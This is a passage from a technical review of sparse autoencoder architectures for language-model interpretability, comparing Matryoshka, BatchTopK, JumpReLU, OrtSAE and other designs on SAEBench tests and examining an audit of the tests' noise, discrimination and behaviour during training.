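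These leads vary widely in size. On SCR, the Matryoshka SAE scores about two-thirds higher than the next best design. Its absorption is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for BatchTopK. Karvonen and colleagues put its margin on tests like these at 30 to 40%. On TPP, zeroing 20 of its latents lowers the target probe's accuracy by nine percentage points more than the other probes' accuracy, while the gap for BatchTopK and JumpReLU is about two points. Its RAVEL lead is only 0.023, on a scale with a useful range of about 0.5 to 0.87. At an L0 of about 160, JumpReLU overtakes it, 0.630 to 0.624.

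The "five of eight" total also counts some closely related successes separately. The nested training was designed to produce low absorption. SCR and TPP both allow 20 latents and test broad concepts such as gender, profession and product category. The first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka SAE this wide are likely to include such concepts, so neither test would reveal much about the quality of the other 63,000.

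The Matryoshka SAE has slightly worse reconstruction. The scale is compressed, so the difference between 0.990 and 0.987 means that it does about 30% more damage to the model's predictions. At an L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues rank the designs on loss recovered, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of them score about the same, and only p-annealing and ReLU score lower.

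That order is a poor guide to results on the other tests. The five designs developed mainly to improve reconstruction (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing) were often hard to tell apart on those tests. Where they differed, the design with better reconstruction sometimes scored worse. For example, Gated SAEs recover more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but consistently have more absorption.

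ReLU SAEs do worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Yet Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did best on sparse probing with one latent. In the 2026 results, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 378 scored 0.819 on this test, the highest of any fully trained SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing may suit ReLU SAEs because it does not penalise shrunken activations or latents that fire too often. It also doesn't use the decoder, unlike all the tests on which ReLU SAEs do worst.

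No architecture clearly wins on autointerp or unlearning. The four autointerp scores in the table lie within 0.031 of each other. Unlearning scores vary widely without favouring one design. When L0 goes from about 80 to 160, BatchTopK's score halves and JumpReLU's rises from 0.133 to 0.308. Each figure comes from a single SAE, so swings like these could be mostly noise.

### What a wider SAE gains and loses

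Karvonen and colleagues studied the effect of width by averaging each design's scores over the L0 range from 40 to 200 at 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and autointerp generally rose with width for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR, which measures how well a design separates concepts, fell for most designs and generally rose only for Matryoshka.

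Exact scores for the 2026 SAEs provide a check. Each cell gives the score at 16,000 latents and then at 65,000, with L0 held at about 80.

| Test | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.985 → 0.987 |
| Autointerp | 0.821 → 0.831 | 0.822 → 0.813 | 0.849 → 0.820 |
| Absorption (1 minus) | 0.907 → 0.750 | 0.865 → 0.729 | 0.993 → 0.980 |
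| SCR, N = 20 | 0.354 → 0.261 | 0.325 → 0.255 | 0.459 → 0.433 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.039 → 0.019 | 0.045 → 0.022 | 0.130 → 0.091 |

Ordinary designs again show large losses on absorption and SCR. Two of the earlier findings hold up less well. The Matryoshka SAE's SCR score falls slightly with width here instead of improving, and at an L0 of 160 it falls from 0.442 to 0.352. It still declines less than BatchTopK's. Autointerp also doesn't rise consistently; across these three designs and both L0 values, it fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 0.029. The different training text or chance might explain some of this.

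The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope extend the comparison to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and autointerp scores improved consistently with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP scores got worse. Google DeepMind trained these SAEs for much longer and on different text, so the trends do not depend on SAEBench's training recipe. But none of them used Matryoshka training, so these results don't show whether that design would keep its advantage at a million latents.

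### Why SCR falls with width

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the decline to feature splitting. If a wider SAE splits gender across more latents, each narrower, then 20 latents cover less of it. A Matryoshka SAE has to keep some general latents in its early prefixes, so it should decline less.

They also consider the simpler explanation that the test changes a smaller fraction of the wider SAE. Twenty latents are 0.12% of an SAE with 16,000 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,000.

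This second explanation is not enough on its own. If the wider SAE still kept gender in the same 20 latents and used its extra 49,000 for other things, zeroing those 20 would remove gender just as effectively as before. The fraction matters only if gender is now spread over more latents, which is itself a form of splitting. It is still unclear whether each of those latents contains only gender. If so, zeroing more of them should restore the score. If they also contain information about professions, zeroing more of them will damage the signal that the probe is supposed to keep.

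Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared the two widths with limits from 5 to 500 latents. They report that designs other than Matryoshka still did worse when wider, which suggests that the pieces are not clean. But the caption to the same results lists ReLU as improving with width too, though it started from the lowest scores of any design. In the 2026 data, with a limit of 20 latents, ReLU got worse with width at all six strengths of the sparsity penalty.

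Karvonen and colleagues had seen a weaker pattern with TopK SAEs in December 2024. With a limit of 10 latents, the smaller SAEs were clearly better at low L0. When each SAE could use its best limit up to 500, the team found no clear advantage for wider SAEs and no longer described the smaller ones as clearly better.

Changing the limit equally for both widths still zeroes a smaller fraction of the wider SAE's latents. A more direct comparison would allow four times as many latents to be zeroed in the wider SAE. SAEBench already computes the scores needed, because its limits include 5 and 20. If an SAE with 65,000 latents did as well with a limit of 20 as one with 16,000 did with a limit of 5, clean splitting would be a sufficient explanation.

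The absorption test provides some separate evidence, since it doesn't limit the number of absorbing latents and most designs still get worse with width. But it can't distinguish the two causes very well, because it can count narrow split latents as absorbing ones.

Too little training is an unlikely cause, although the widest SAEBench SAEs had fewer examples for each latent because all the SAEs saw the same number of tokens. In the 2026 results, when the training data for a 65,000-latent BatchTopK SAE increased from 50 million to 500 million activations, its SCR score fell from 0.339 to 0.261 and its absorption rose from 0.117 to 0.250.

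### The best L0 depends on the test

The effect of L0 is easiest to see within one architecture. These are the 2026 scores for fully trained ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, with absorption again shown as 1 minus the raw score:

| L0 | Loss recovered | Autointerp | Absorption | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.964 | 0.849 | 0.726 | 0.207 | 0.010 | 0.484 |
| 163 | 0.977 | 0.802 | 0.746 | 0.273 | 0.017 | 0.521 |
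| 271 | 0.984 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.283 | 0.021 | 0.554 |
| 564 | 0.990 | 0.749 | 0.890 | 0.277 | 0.027 | 0.594 |
| 914 | 0.993 | 0.734 | 0.942 | 0.261 | 0.030 | 0.637 |
| 1,290 | 0.995 | 0.712 | 0.947 | 0.268 | 0.030 | 0.641 |

Autointerp scores fall steadily as more latents fire, while loss recovered, absorption, TPP and RAVEL improve. SCR peaks in the middle of the range. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same pattern across their collection and add that sparse probing sometimes does best at a moderate L0. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

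Scores often vary more within this one design than between designs. Going from an L0 of 84 to 564 adds 0.11 to the RAVEL score, nearly five times the Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK in the first table. A new architecture could easily appear better on RAVEL because its SAEs were slightly denser than the baseline's. The best L0 also varies by design. ReLU's SCR score peaks at an L0 of 271 here, whereas BatchTopK of the same width scores 0.354 at 80 and 0.328 at 160.

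SAEs score best on TPP, as on RAVEL, at L0 values above 400, well beyond the range of 20 to 200 where earlier work had found the most interpretable latents. Karvonen and colleagues had not expected this on either test. They suggest that both results occur because a low L0 packs several concepts into each latent.

RAVEL's trained mask may also contribute, since it benefits from a wider choice of latents. TPP has no such mask, and density could lower its score because the limit of 20 latents covers a smaller part of what is active in a dense SAE. But density could also raise the score. A latent that fires on many tokens of a biography can contribute more to a probe than one that fires on a single word, so zeroing it has a larger effect, whether or not a person could interpret it. The untrained SAE in the 2024 study had an L0 of about 9,000 and did relatively well on TPP, which fits this explanation.

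Neither explanation accounts for why SCR, which zeroes latents in the same way as TPP, does not favour a high L0. Karvonen and colleagues called the difference confusing in the beta, and the full paper still lists it as unexpected. Until someone explains it, a gain on TPP from raising L0 is weak evidence that an SAE separates concepts better.

### OrtSAE and the cost of less absorption

Since SAEBench appeared, designers of new SAEs have used Matryoshka as the one to beat on absorption. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, tried to get its benefits without nested training. When a latent for "short" absorbs "starts with S", its decoder direction moves towards that of the latent for S. OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with an extra penalty on overlaps of this kind:

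$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(\max_{j \in C(i),\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Bigr)^2 .$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $C(i)$ is the group containing latent $i$. At every training step, the method randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192 and finds each latent's closest neighbour within its group, because comparing every pair would take far longer in a wide SAE. The groups change at each step, so two similar latents will eventually be in the same group.

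For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report that OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than BatchTopK and a 6% higher SCR score. Their report of 9% more distinct features is misleading, because it means that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in the BatchTopK SAE. In the reverse comparison, the figure was 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents.

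They give exact scores for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3-8B, also at an L0 of 70. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. In this table, lower absorption is better.

| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Absorption | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
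| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.490 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.191 |

OrtSAE looks like a compromise between BatchTopK and Matryoshka. It removes a little over half of BatchTopK's absorption and lowers explained variance by 0.007. Matryoshka removes about 90% but lowers explained variance by 0.032 on Gemma and 0.047 on Llama. On SCR, OrtSAE gains 0.014 on Gemma and 0.048 on Llama, while Matryoshka gains 0.077 and 0.088. Korznikov and colleagues found that OrtSAE improved modestly on TPP, where Matryoshka was again ahead, and that the three designs differed little on sparse probing, RAVEL or autointerp.

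The OrtSAE paper also reports a 15% reduction in how far latents combine several concepts, as in the "red triangle" example. To measure this, a second, smaller SAE was trained on the decoder directions of the first. The better it could rebuild those directions from a few shared parts, the more composite the latents were judged to be. OrtSAE's penalty pushes decoder directions apart, so they have fewer shared parts almost by construction. This improvement is therefore weaker evidence than the absorption scores, which come from a test that the penalty targets less directly.

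### Reusing a core of Matryoshka latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, built on the Matryoshka design instead of competing with it. They wanted a small set of latents that would remain useful each time they trained a new SAE. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a "core" of latents takes part in every reconstruction.
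2. Score each latent in the smallest prefix by multiplying its activation by its estimated effect on the model's next-token loss.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Start a new SAE with the encoder directions of those latents frozen as its core, and everything else reset.

Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven cycles of 500 million tokens each, with 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 320. The final two cycles shared 197 core latents, which they then used to train new SAEs at each of SAEBench's six L0 targets. The distilled core stayed active, whereas a core of 197 random directions in a control run fell almost entirely out of use during training. The procedure had therefore found directions useful to a new SAE.

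The new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, most clearly absorption and RAVEL, but did much worse on autointerp at the lowest L0 values. Martin-Linares and Ling plot these results but do not state the size of the gains. If ordinary Matryoshka SAEs already scored as well on absorption as the 0.98 in the 2026 data, there can't have been much room for improvement on that test, at least at moderate L0.

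In the main version, the core latents are exempt from the limit on active latents, so these SAEs are denser than their targets suggest. Martin-Linares and Ling also trained a version in which the limit included the core and report similar trends, so the exemption is unlikely to explain all the gains. The core by itself also can't explain the drop in autointerp, because a random sample of 1,000 latents from an SAE this wide would contain only about three from the core, unless many of the others were dead. The frozen core seems to have made the remaining latents harder to describe at low L0.

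The seven cycles used 3.5 billion tokens in total. Once the core exists, each new SAE takes no more training than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, so the method best suits someone who plans to train many SAEs on the same layer.

### Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for the successor to Gemma Scope. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most layers have SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0 values of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model have a wider choice of SAEs, with up to a million latents and an L0 of 10, 50 or 150.

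These SAEs combine the nested loss with JumpReLU thresholds, whereas SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs use BatchTopK. They are also trained with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the target L0, and another on latents that fire very often. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws". This fits the SAEBench results on absorption, but the new release changed the language models, the penalties and the loss together, so comparing it with the original Gemma Scope would not show how much of any improvement came from the nesting.

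### Similar scores from different latents

Karvonen and colleagues also tested TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in training and found that many scores reached most of their final value within 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run. They warned that small later gains in score might still reflect large changes in quality.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* examined this by training separate SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations. For BatchTopK with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, the smallest amount of data was nearly enough to match the full run on several tests:

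| Training activations | Loss recovered | Autointerp | SCR | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.352 | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.356 | 0.729 | 0.578 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.354 | 0.765 | 0.573 |

(The paper says that all the runs had the same number of training steps and used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, however, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps, while the full run needs 244,000. The small runs must have had either fewer steps or more data than this description implies.)

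Choosing the training activations for variety instead of at random raised autointerp scores in 79% of comparisons. For a 65,000-latent BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, the score rose from 0.785 to 0.848. But its L0 also fell from 80 to 53, and its loss recovered fell from 0.980 to 0.954. A lower L0 usually raises autointerp and reduces loss recovered, so the choice of data may explain only part of the higher score.

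The latents differed between runs much more than the scores did. The study paired each latent in a smaller run with one in the full run. It counted a match only if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same partner, with cosine similarities above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For ReLU, the share rose from 28% after 5 million activations to 47% after 50 million.

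Many of the unmatched latents still had a recognisable counterpart. At 5 million activations, matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for two-thirds of the BatchTopK latents, although the paired directions were usually not close. In one such ReLU pair, the latent from the small run had a description about medical topics, while its partner from the full run had one about mathematical expressions and code. More data would probably not remove all of the mismatch, because earlier work cited in the study found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn substantially different latents from different random seeds. The 29% would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the match between two full runs with different seeds.

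## Repeating the tests to measure noise and discrimination

Most comparisons of SAE architectures rest on one score per SAE, and a single score gives no hint of how far it would move if someone ran the test again. Chanin's audit of May 2026 measured this. (ICML, which had published SAEBench a year earlier, also lists Chanin's paper.) The audit covers sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, autointerp and RAVEL, and starts from five requirements for a good metric:

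1. Where the true features are known, better SAEs get higher scores.
2. The score rises as an SAE trains.
3. The same SAE gets the same score whatever the random seed.
4. Differences between SAEs are much larger than the score's jitter from one checkpoint to the next.
5. Settings that ought to be interchangeable, such as two values of k, rank SAEs in the same order.

Testing the first requirement takes synthetic data. For the other four, Chanin used SAEs trained on real language models, in two experiments.

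### Five runs on one SAE

In the simpler experiment, Chanin ran each test five times, with a different seed each time, on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin turned off activation caching so that no run could reuse another's data. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in its scores is reseed noise. The relative noise in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

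| Score | Mean | Relative noise | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.035 |
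| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, top-20 | 0.263 | 3.2% | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.025 | 39% | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| TPP, top-20 | 0.045 | 36% | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 0.039 |

(The last column for SCR at top-20 and TPP at top-10 and top-20 applies Chanin's formula to the published standard deviations.)

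Relative noise depends on where a test's scale starts, so it can make a test look noisier or steadier than it is. TPP's 39% is high mainly because its score is close to zero; in absolute terms, its noise at top-10 is about the same as that of sparse probing at k = 1. Autointerp looks steadier than it is because its useful range starts at about 0.71. Its standard deviation of 0.004 is 0.5% of the mean but about 3% of the part of the score above 0.71, which is close to the figure for SCR.

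Some of the autointerp noise comes from sampling a new set of 1,000 latents in each run. When Chanin kept the latents fixed, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on this SAE, but it did not fall on the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE. The language models that write and judge the descriptions therefore add much of the noise.

Chanin repeated the exercise on that smaller SAE and on one each for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. The probing tests had little noise on all four SAEs. Chanin reports that standard deviations differ between SAEs by up to about twofold, but the audit's tables show much larger differences for SCR and TPP. At top-20, the standard deviation of TPP was 0.021 on the smaller Gemma SAE and 0.001 on the GPT-2 one. At top-500, the standard deviation of SCR ranged from 0.007 on the Llama SAE to 0.060 on the GPT-2 one. Anyone relying on these two tests would need to measure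 the noise on their own SAEs.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose someone tests two SAEs once each. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reseed noise, the difference between the scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, since both scores contribute. Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly. The audit estimates it from five runs as $s$, and five runs leave four degrees of freedom, so the usual 95% test uses the $t$-distribution with that number:

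$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

With $\sigma$ known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77. The increase to 3.93 is the price of having only five runs.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for SAEs with 65,000 latents. On SCR at top-20, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.433 and BatchTopK 0.261. The standard deviation is 0.008, so a difference needs to exceed about 0.03 to stand out from reseed noise, which can't plausibly explain this gap of 0.172. On TPP, the same two SAEs differ by 0.072, slightly above the threshold of about 0.06. On sparse probing, the Matryoshka SAE's lead of 0.006 over ReLU is too small to distinguish from noise, because the threshold is 0.035. The same is true of OrtSAE's gain of 0.014 over BatchTopK on SCR for Gemma-2-2B, if each of those scores came from a single run.

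Averaging over several seeds helps. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the formula in the audit becomes

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S} .$$

For three runs this gives $2.776 \times 0.816\,s \approx 2.27\,s$, and for five runs $2.306 \times 0.632\,s \approx 1.46\,s$. The audit's text instead gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which do not follow from its formula and would count too many differences as significant. The $1.6\,s$ figure comes from treating $\sigma$ as known. For TPP at top-20, the correct multipliers lower the threshold from about 0.06 with one run to 0.036 with three and 0.023 with five.

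Chanin also compared the averages for the 16,000-latent SAE with the scores that SAEBench's developers had published for it. Eight of the nine scores agreed to within 0.012. The ninth, SCR at top-500, differed by 0.042, slightly more than its standard deviation of 0.037 on that SAE. Chanin therefore seems to have run the same tests as the developers.

### Why RAVEL's average is so steady

RAVEL has a puzzling pattern in the noise table. Its score is the plain average of Cause (how often the edit changes the intended attribute) and Isolation (how often the other attributes survive). On the larger Gemma SAE, Cause had a standard deviation of 0.019 and Isolation 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of

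$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.019^2 + 0.018^2} \approx 0.013 .$$

The measured value was 0.001. The errors must have cancelled almost perfectly, with a correlation close to −1.

This probably happens because Karvonen and colleagues train a single mask to choose RAVEL's latents for both goals. A mask that copies a few more latents from Tokyo to Paris will change the country more often, but it will also disturb the language more often. A new seed can therefore raise one score and lower the other while leaving their average nearly the same. On the 16,000-latent SAE the cancellation was weaker, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.011 for the two scores and 0.003 for their average.

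Retraining the SAE seems to have a similar effect. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which Chanin co-wrote, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report spreads over five training seeds of 0.018 for Cause, 0.021 for Isolation and 0.009 for the average. So it is reasonable to compare SAEs on the average. If each SAE has had only one run, a claim that one is better at Cause alone needs a difference of about 0.075.

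### Telling four very different SAEs apart

Low reseed noise is of little use if all SAEs get the same score, so Chanin checked whether the tests could distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at each of two L0s, 50 and 100. Each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as SAEBench's own SAEs, and Chanin ran the tests on 28 checkpoints saved during training.

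For each score, the audit reports a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores after the first 100 million tokens. The noise is the standard deviation of one SAE's scores around a smooth curve fitted to its checkpoints, so steady improvement does not count as noise.

| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 14.2 |
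| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, top-2 to top-20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, top-50 and top-100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| Sparse probing, k = 10 | 2.8 |
| RAVEL, average | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| SCR, top-50 and above | 1.5 |
| TPP, top-5, top-10 and top-500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 1.0 |
| RAVEL, Isolation | 0.7 |

A ratio $R$ is easier to interpret as the probability of ranking two SAEs correctly. If both spreads are roughly bell-shaped, one checkpoint from each SAE will put them in the order of their average scores with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arctan(R)/\pi$. This probability is 75% for a ratio of 1, 84% for autointerp's 1.8 and about 95% for sae-probes. Chanin calls choosing a winner at ratios of 2 or below "roughly a coin flip", which seems too harsh for two SAEs, though finding the best of four is harder.

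Any stable difference between SAEs raises the ratio, whether or not it relates to quality. The audit recommends RAVEL and autointerp and advises against SCR, even though SCR at small top-N has a higher ratio than either. A score that only tracked L0 could also have a high ratio, because two of the SAEs had twice the L0 of the other two. Each SAE also came from a single training run, so part of the signal could be due to chance variation in training.

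### Twelve runs of four similar SAEs

Researchers more often want to know whether a small change to a design helps. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, all with an L0 of 100, that differed in one setting. At every training step, each drew between one and four prefix lengths at random, in addition to the full width. With three training seeds per variant and 300 million tokens per run, this made twelve SAEs. (Testing proved much more expensive than training. Training both groups of SAEs took about 84 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, and scoring their checkpoints took 500 to 650.)

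The audit splits the variance of each score into three parts: $V_{\text{variant}}$ between the averages of the four variants, $V_{\text{seed}}$ between training seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ between the checkpoints of one run. It then reports each part's share of the sum. Here are some of the 34 scores:

| Score | Variant | Checkpoint | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
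| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

To decide which shares were too large to be due to chance, Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of pure noise. The variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one panel in a thousand. Seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four of them are basic measures: reconstruction error, two other measures of reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are the remaining scores above 0.20 in the table. Because three of the seven scores measure reconstruction, they represent fewer than seven independent successes.

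RAVEL's place among them is doubtful. The simulation treated all 27 scores of a variant as independent, but checkpoints from one training run tend to score high or low together. If the variants were equally good, their averages over three seeds would still differ by chance, with a variance of about $V_{\text{seed}}/3$. The ratio $3V_{\text{variant}}/V_{\text{seed}}$ should then be near 1, and with four variants and three seeds it would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time. Calculated from the rounded shares, the ratio is about 10 for sae-probes at k = 1 and 8 at k = 5, but only 2.9 for RAVEL. This stricter test therefore supports the claim that sae-probes can separate these variants, but not that RAVEL can.

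For nine of the 34 scores, each training seed produced a different best variant. These include SCR at top-10, TPP at top-10 and top-20, and sparse probing at k = 1. A researcher who trained each variant once and reported one of these scores could have found any of three variants to be the best, depending on the seed. Chanin rightly treats this as an illustration rather than further proof, since if winners were drawn at random, all three would differ for about 13 of the 34 scores (38%).

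Agreement between seeds isn't enough to trust a score either. The same variant ranked first on TPP at top-500 with all three seeds, but that score falls during training, so the variant ranked first because its score had fallen the least.

### Agreement between the tests

Chanin also used rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) to check whether different scores put the SAEs in the same order. The average correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs and 0.08, or almost no agreement, among the four similar Matryoshka variants. Both averages exclude scores with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1.

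Some disagreement between tests is desirable, because SAEBench deliberately measures several capabilities. Disagreement within one test is harder to justify. On the Matryoshka variants, sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. But a correlation like that can easily arise by chance with only four SAEs to rank, and this comparison used one training seed. The average of 0.44 may also somewhat overstate agreement between the tests, because it counts the same test at several values of k or top-N as separate scores.

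### Scores that fall during training

The audit's most damaging result for SCR and TPP comes from the long training runs. Chanin fitted a straight line to each score over the part of training after the first 100 million tokens. The table gives the slopes for TPP in score points per billion tokens.

| Top-N | BatchTopK, L0 50 | BatchTopK, L0 100 | Matryoshka, L0 50 | Matryoshka, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
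| 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.039 |
| 20 | −0.017 | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.007 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| 100 | −0.046 | −0.056 | −0.028 | −0.029 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.046 |

As training continues, TPP falls for all four SAEs at a top-N of 50 or more. SCR falls even at top-10 for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but rises by 0.005 for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50. At the faster rate of decline, SCR drops by about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, three times the smallest reliable difference between two single runs. Scores on sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerp and the RAVEL average all rise during the same training.

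The case against TPP is weaker than the case against SCR at commonly used settings. Chanin treats 10 as the standard top-N, and SAEBench's main results use 20. TPP rises for all four SAEs at 10 and for three of the four at 20. The objections to TPP at these settings are that it is noisy and that it matches known features in synthetic data poorly.

The 2024 study that introduced the automated tests, by Karvonen and colleagues, found that both scores rose with training on average. Much of the apparent contradiction with these results comes from measuring different stages of training. The 2024 SAEs trained on 200 million tokens, with checkpoints at 0%, 1%, 10%, 31% and 100%. The first four checkpoints fall within the first 62 million tokens, while the audit's slopes start after 100 million. Both scores could easily rise early and decline later. The audit claims that falling scores make an untrained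 SAE look better than a trained one, but its slopes can't show that because they leave out the start of training.

The studies differ in other ways too. In 2024 the SAEs were ReLU and TopK instead of BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and were at layer 19 instead of layer 12. A language-model judge also filtered the latents before ablation in 2024. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matter.

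*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a partial check. It found that TPP hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million activations and that SCR rose and fell without a consistent trend. The SCR score of the 65,000-latent BatchTopK SAE fell, though, as its data grew from 50 million to 500 million activations, which fits the audit.

A falling score is a fault in the test only if SAEs really improve throughout training. Training rewards sparse, accurate reconstruction, and absorption is one way to achieve it. In the same BatchTopK comparison, absorption roughly doubled as SCR fell. The decline in SCR might therefore reflect a real loss of separation between concepts, in which case the test would fail the audit's second requirement for correctly measuring that loss. But this doesn't explain why TPP rises at top-10 and falls at top-50 on the same SAEs, or why it falls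 for Matryoshka SAEs, which have little absorption. The synthetic results make the audit's argument against the two tests much stronger than it would be with the training curves alone.

### How far the audit's results extend

Chanin acknowledges that all the training runs used one layer of one language model, that three seeds are the minimum for splitting up the variance, and that the Matryoshka variants may still have been improving after 300 million tokens.

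Reconstruction error is also an awkward standard for judging the other scores, because its ranking is steady but a poor guide for SAE designers. It ranked the Matryoshka variants in the same order with every seed, and the variant that drew the fewest prefixes per step always came first. This is unsurprising, since nesting reduces reconstruction accuracy somewhat, and designers accept that loss to get better latents. Sae-probes at k = 5 was also consistent across seeds, but it ranked the variant that drew two prefixes per step first.

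So far, not all researchers have followed the audit's advice. Vafaii and colleagues evaluated their new SAE in October 2026 with sae-probes and RAVEL. A month later, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, still used SCR and TPP to study how SAEs fare when a language model trains repeatedly on its own output. They relied mainly on sparse probing, treated SCR and TPP as complementary evidence, and fine-tuned each SAE with three seeds. If their SAEs were as noisy as the larger Gemma SAE, then with three runs per SAE, a difference in TPP at top-20 would still have to exceed about 0.036 to be distinguishable from noise.

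## Running the tests on random and damaged SAEs

A score can be steady from run to run and still measure something unrelated to what the SAE learned. One way to check is to run a null control, which repeats the test after removing the learned structure, for example by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. If the score depends on that structure, it should fall. The new score is what an SAE can get without the learned structure.

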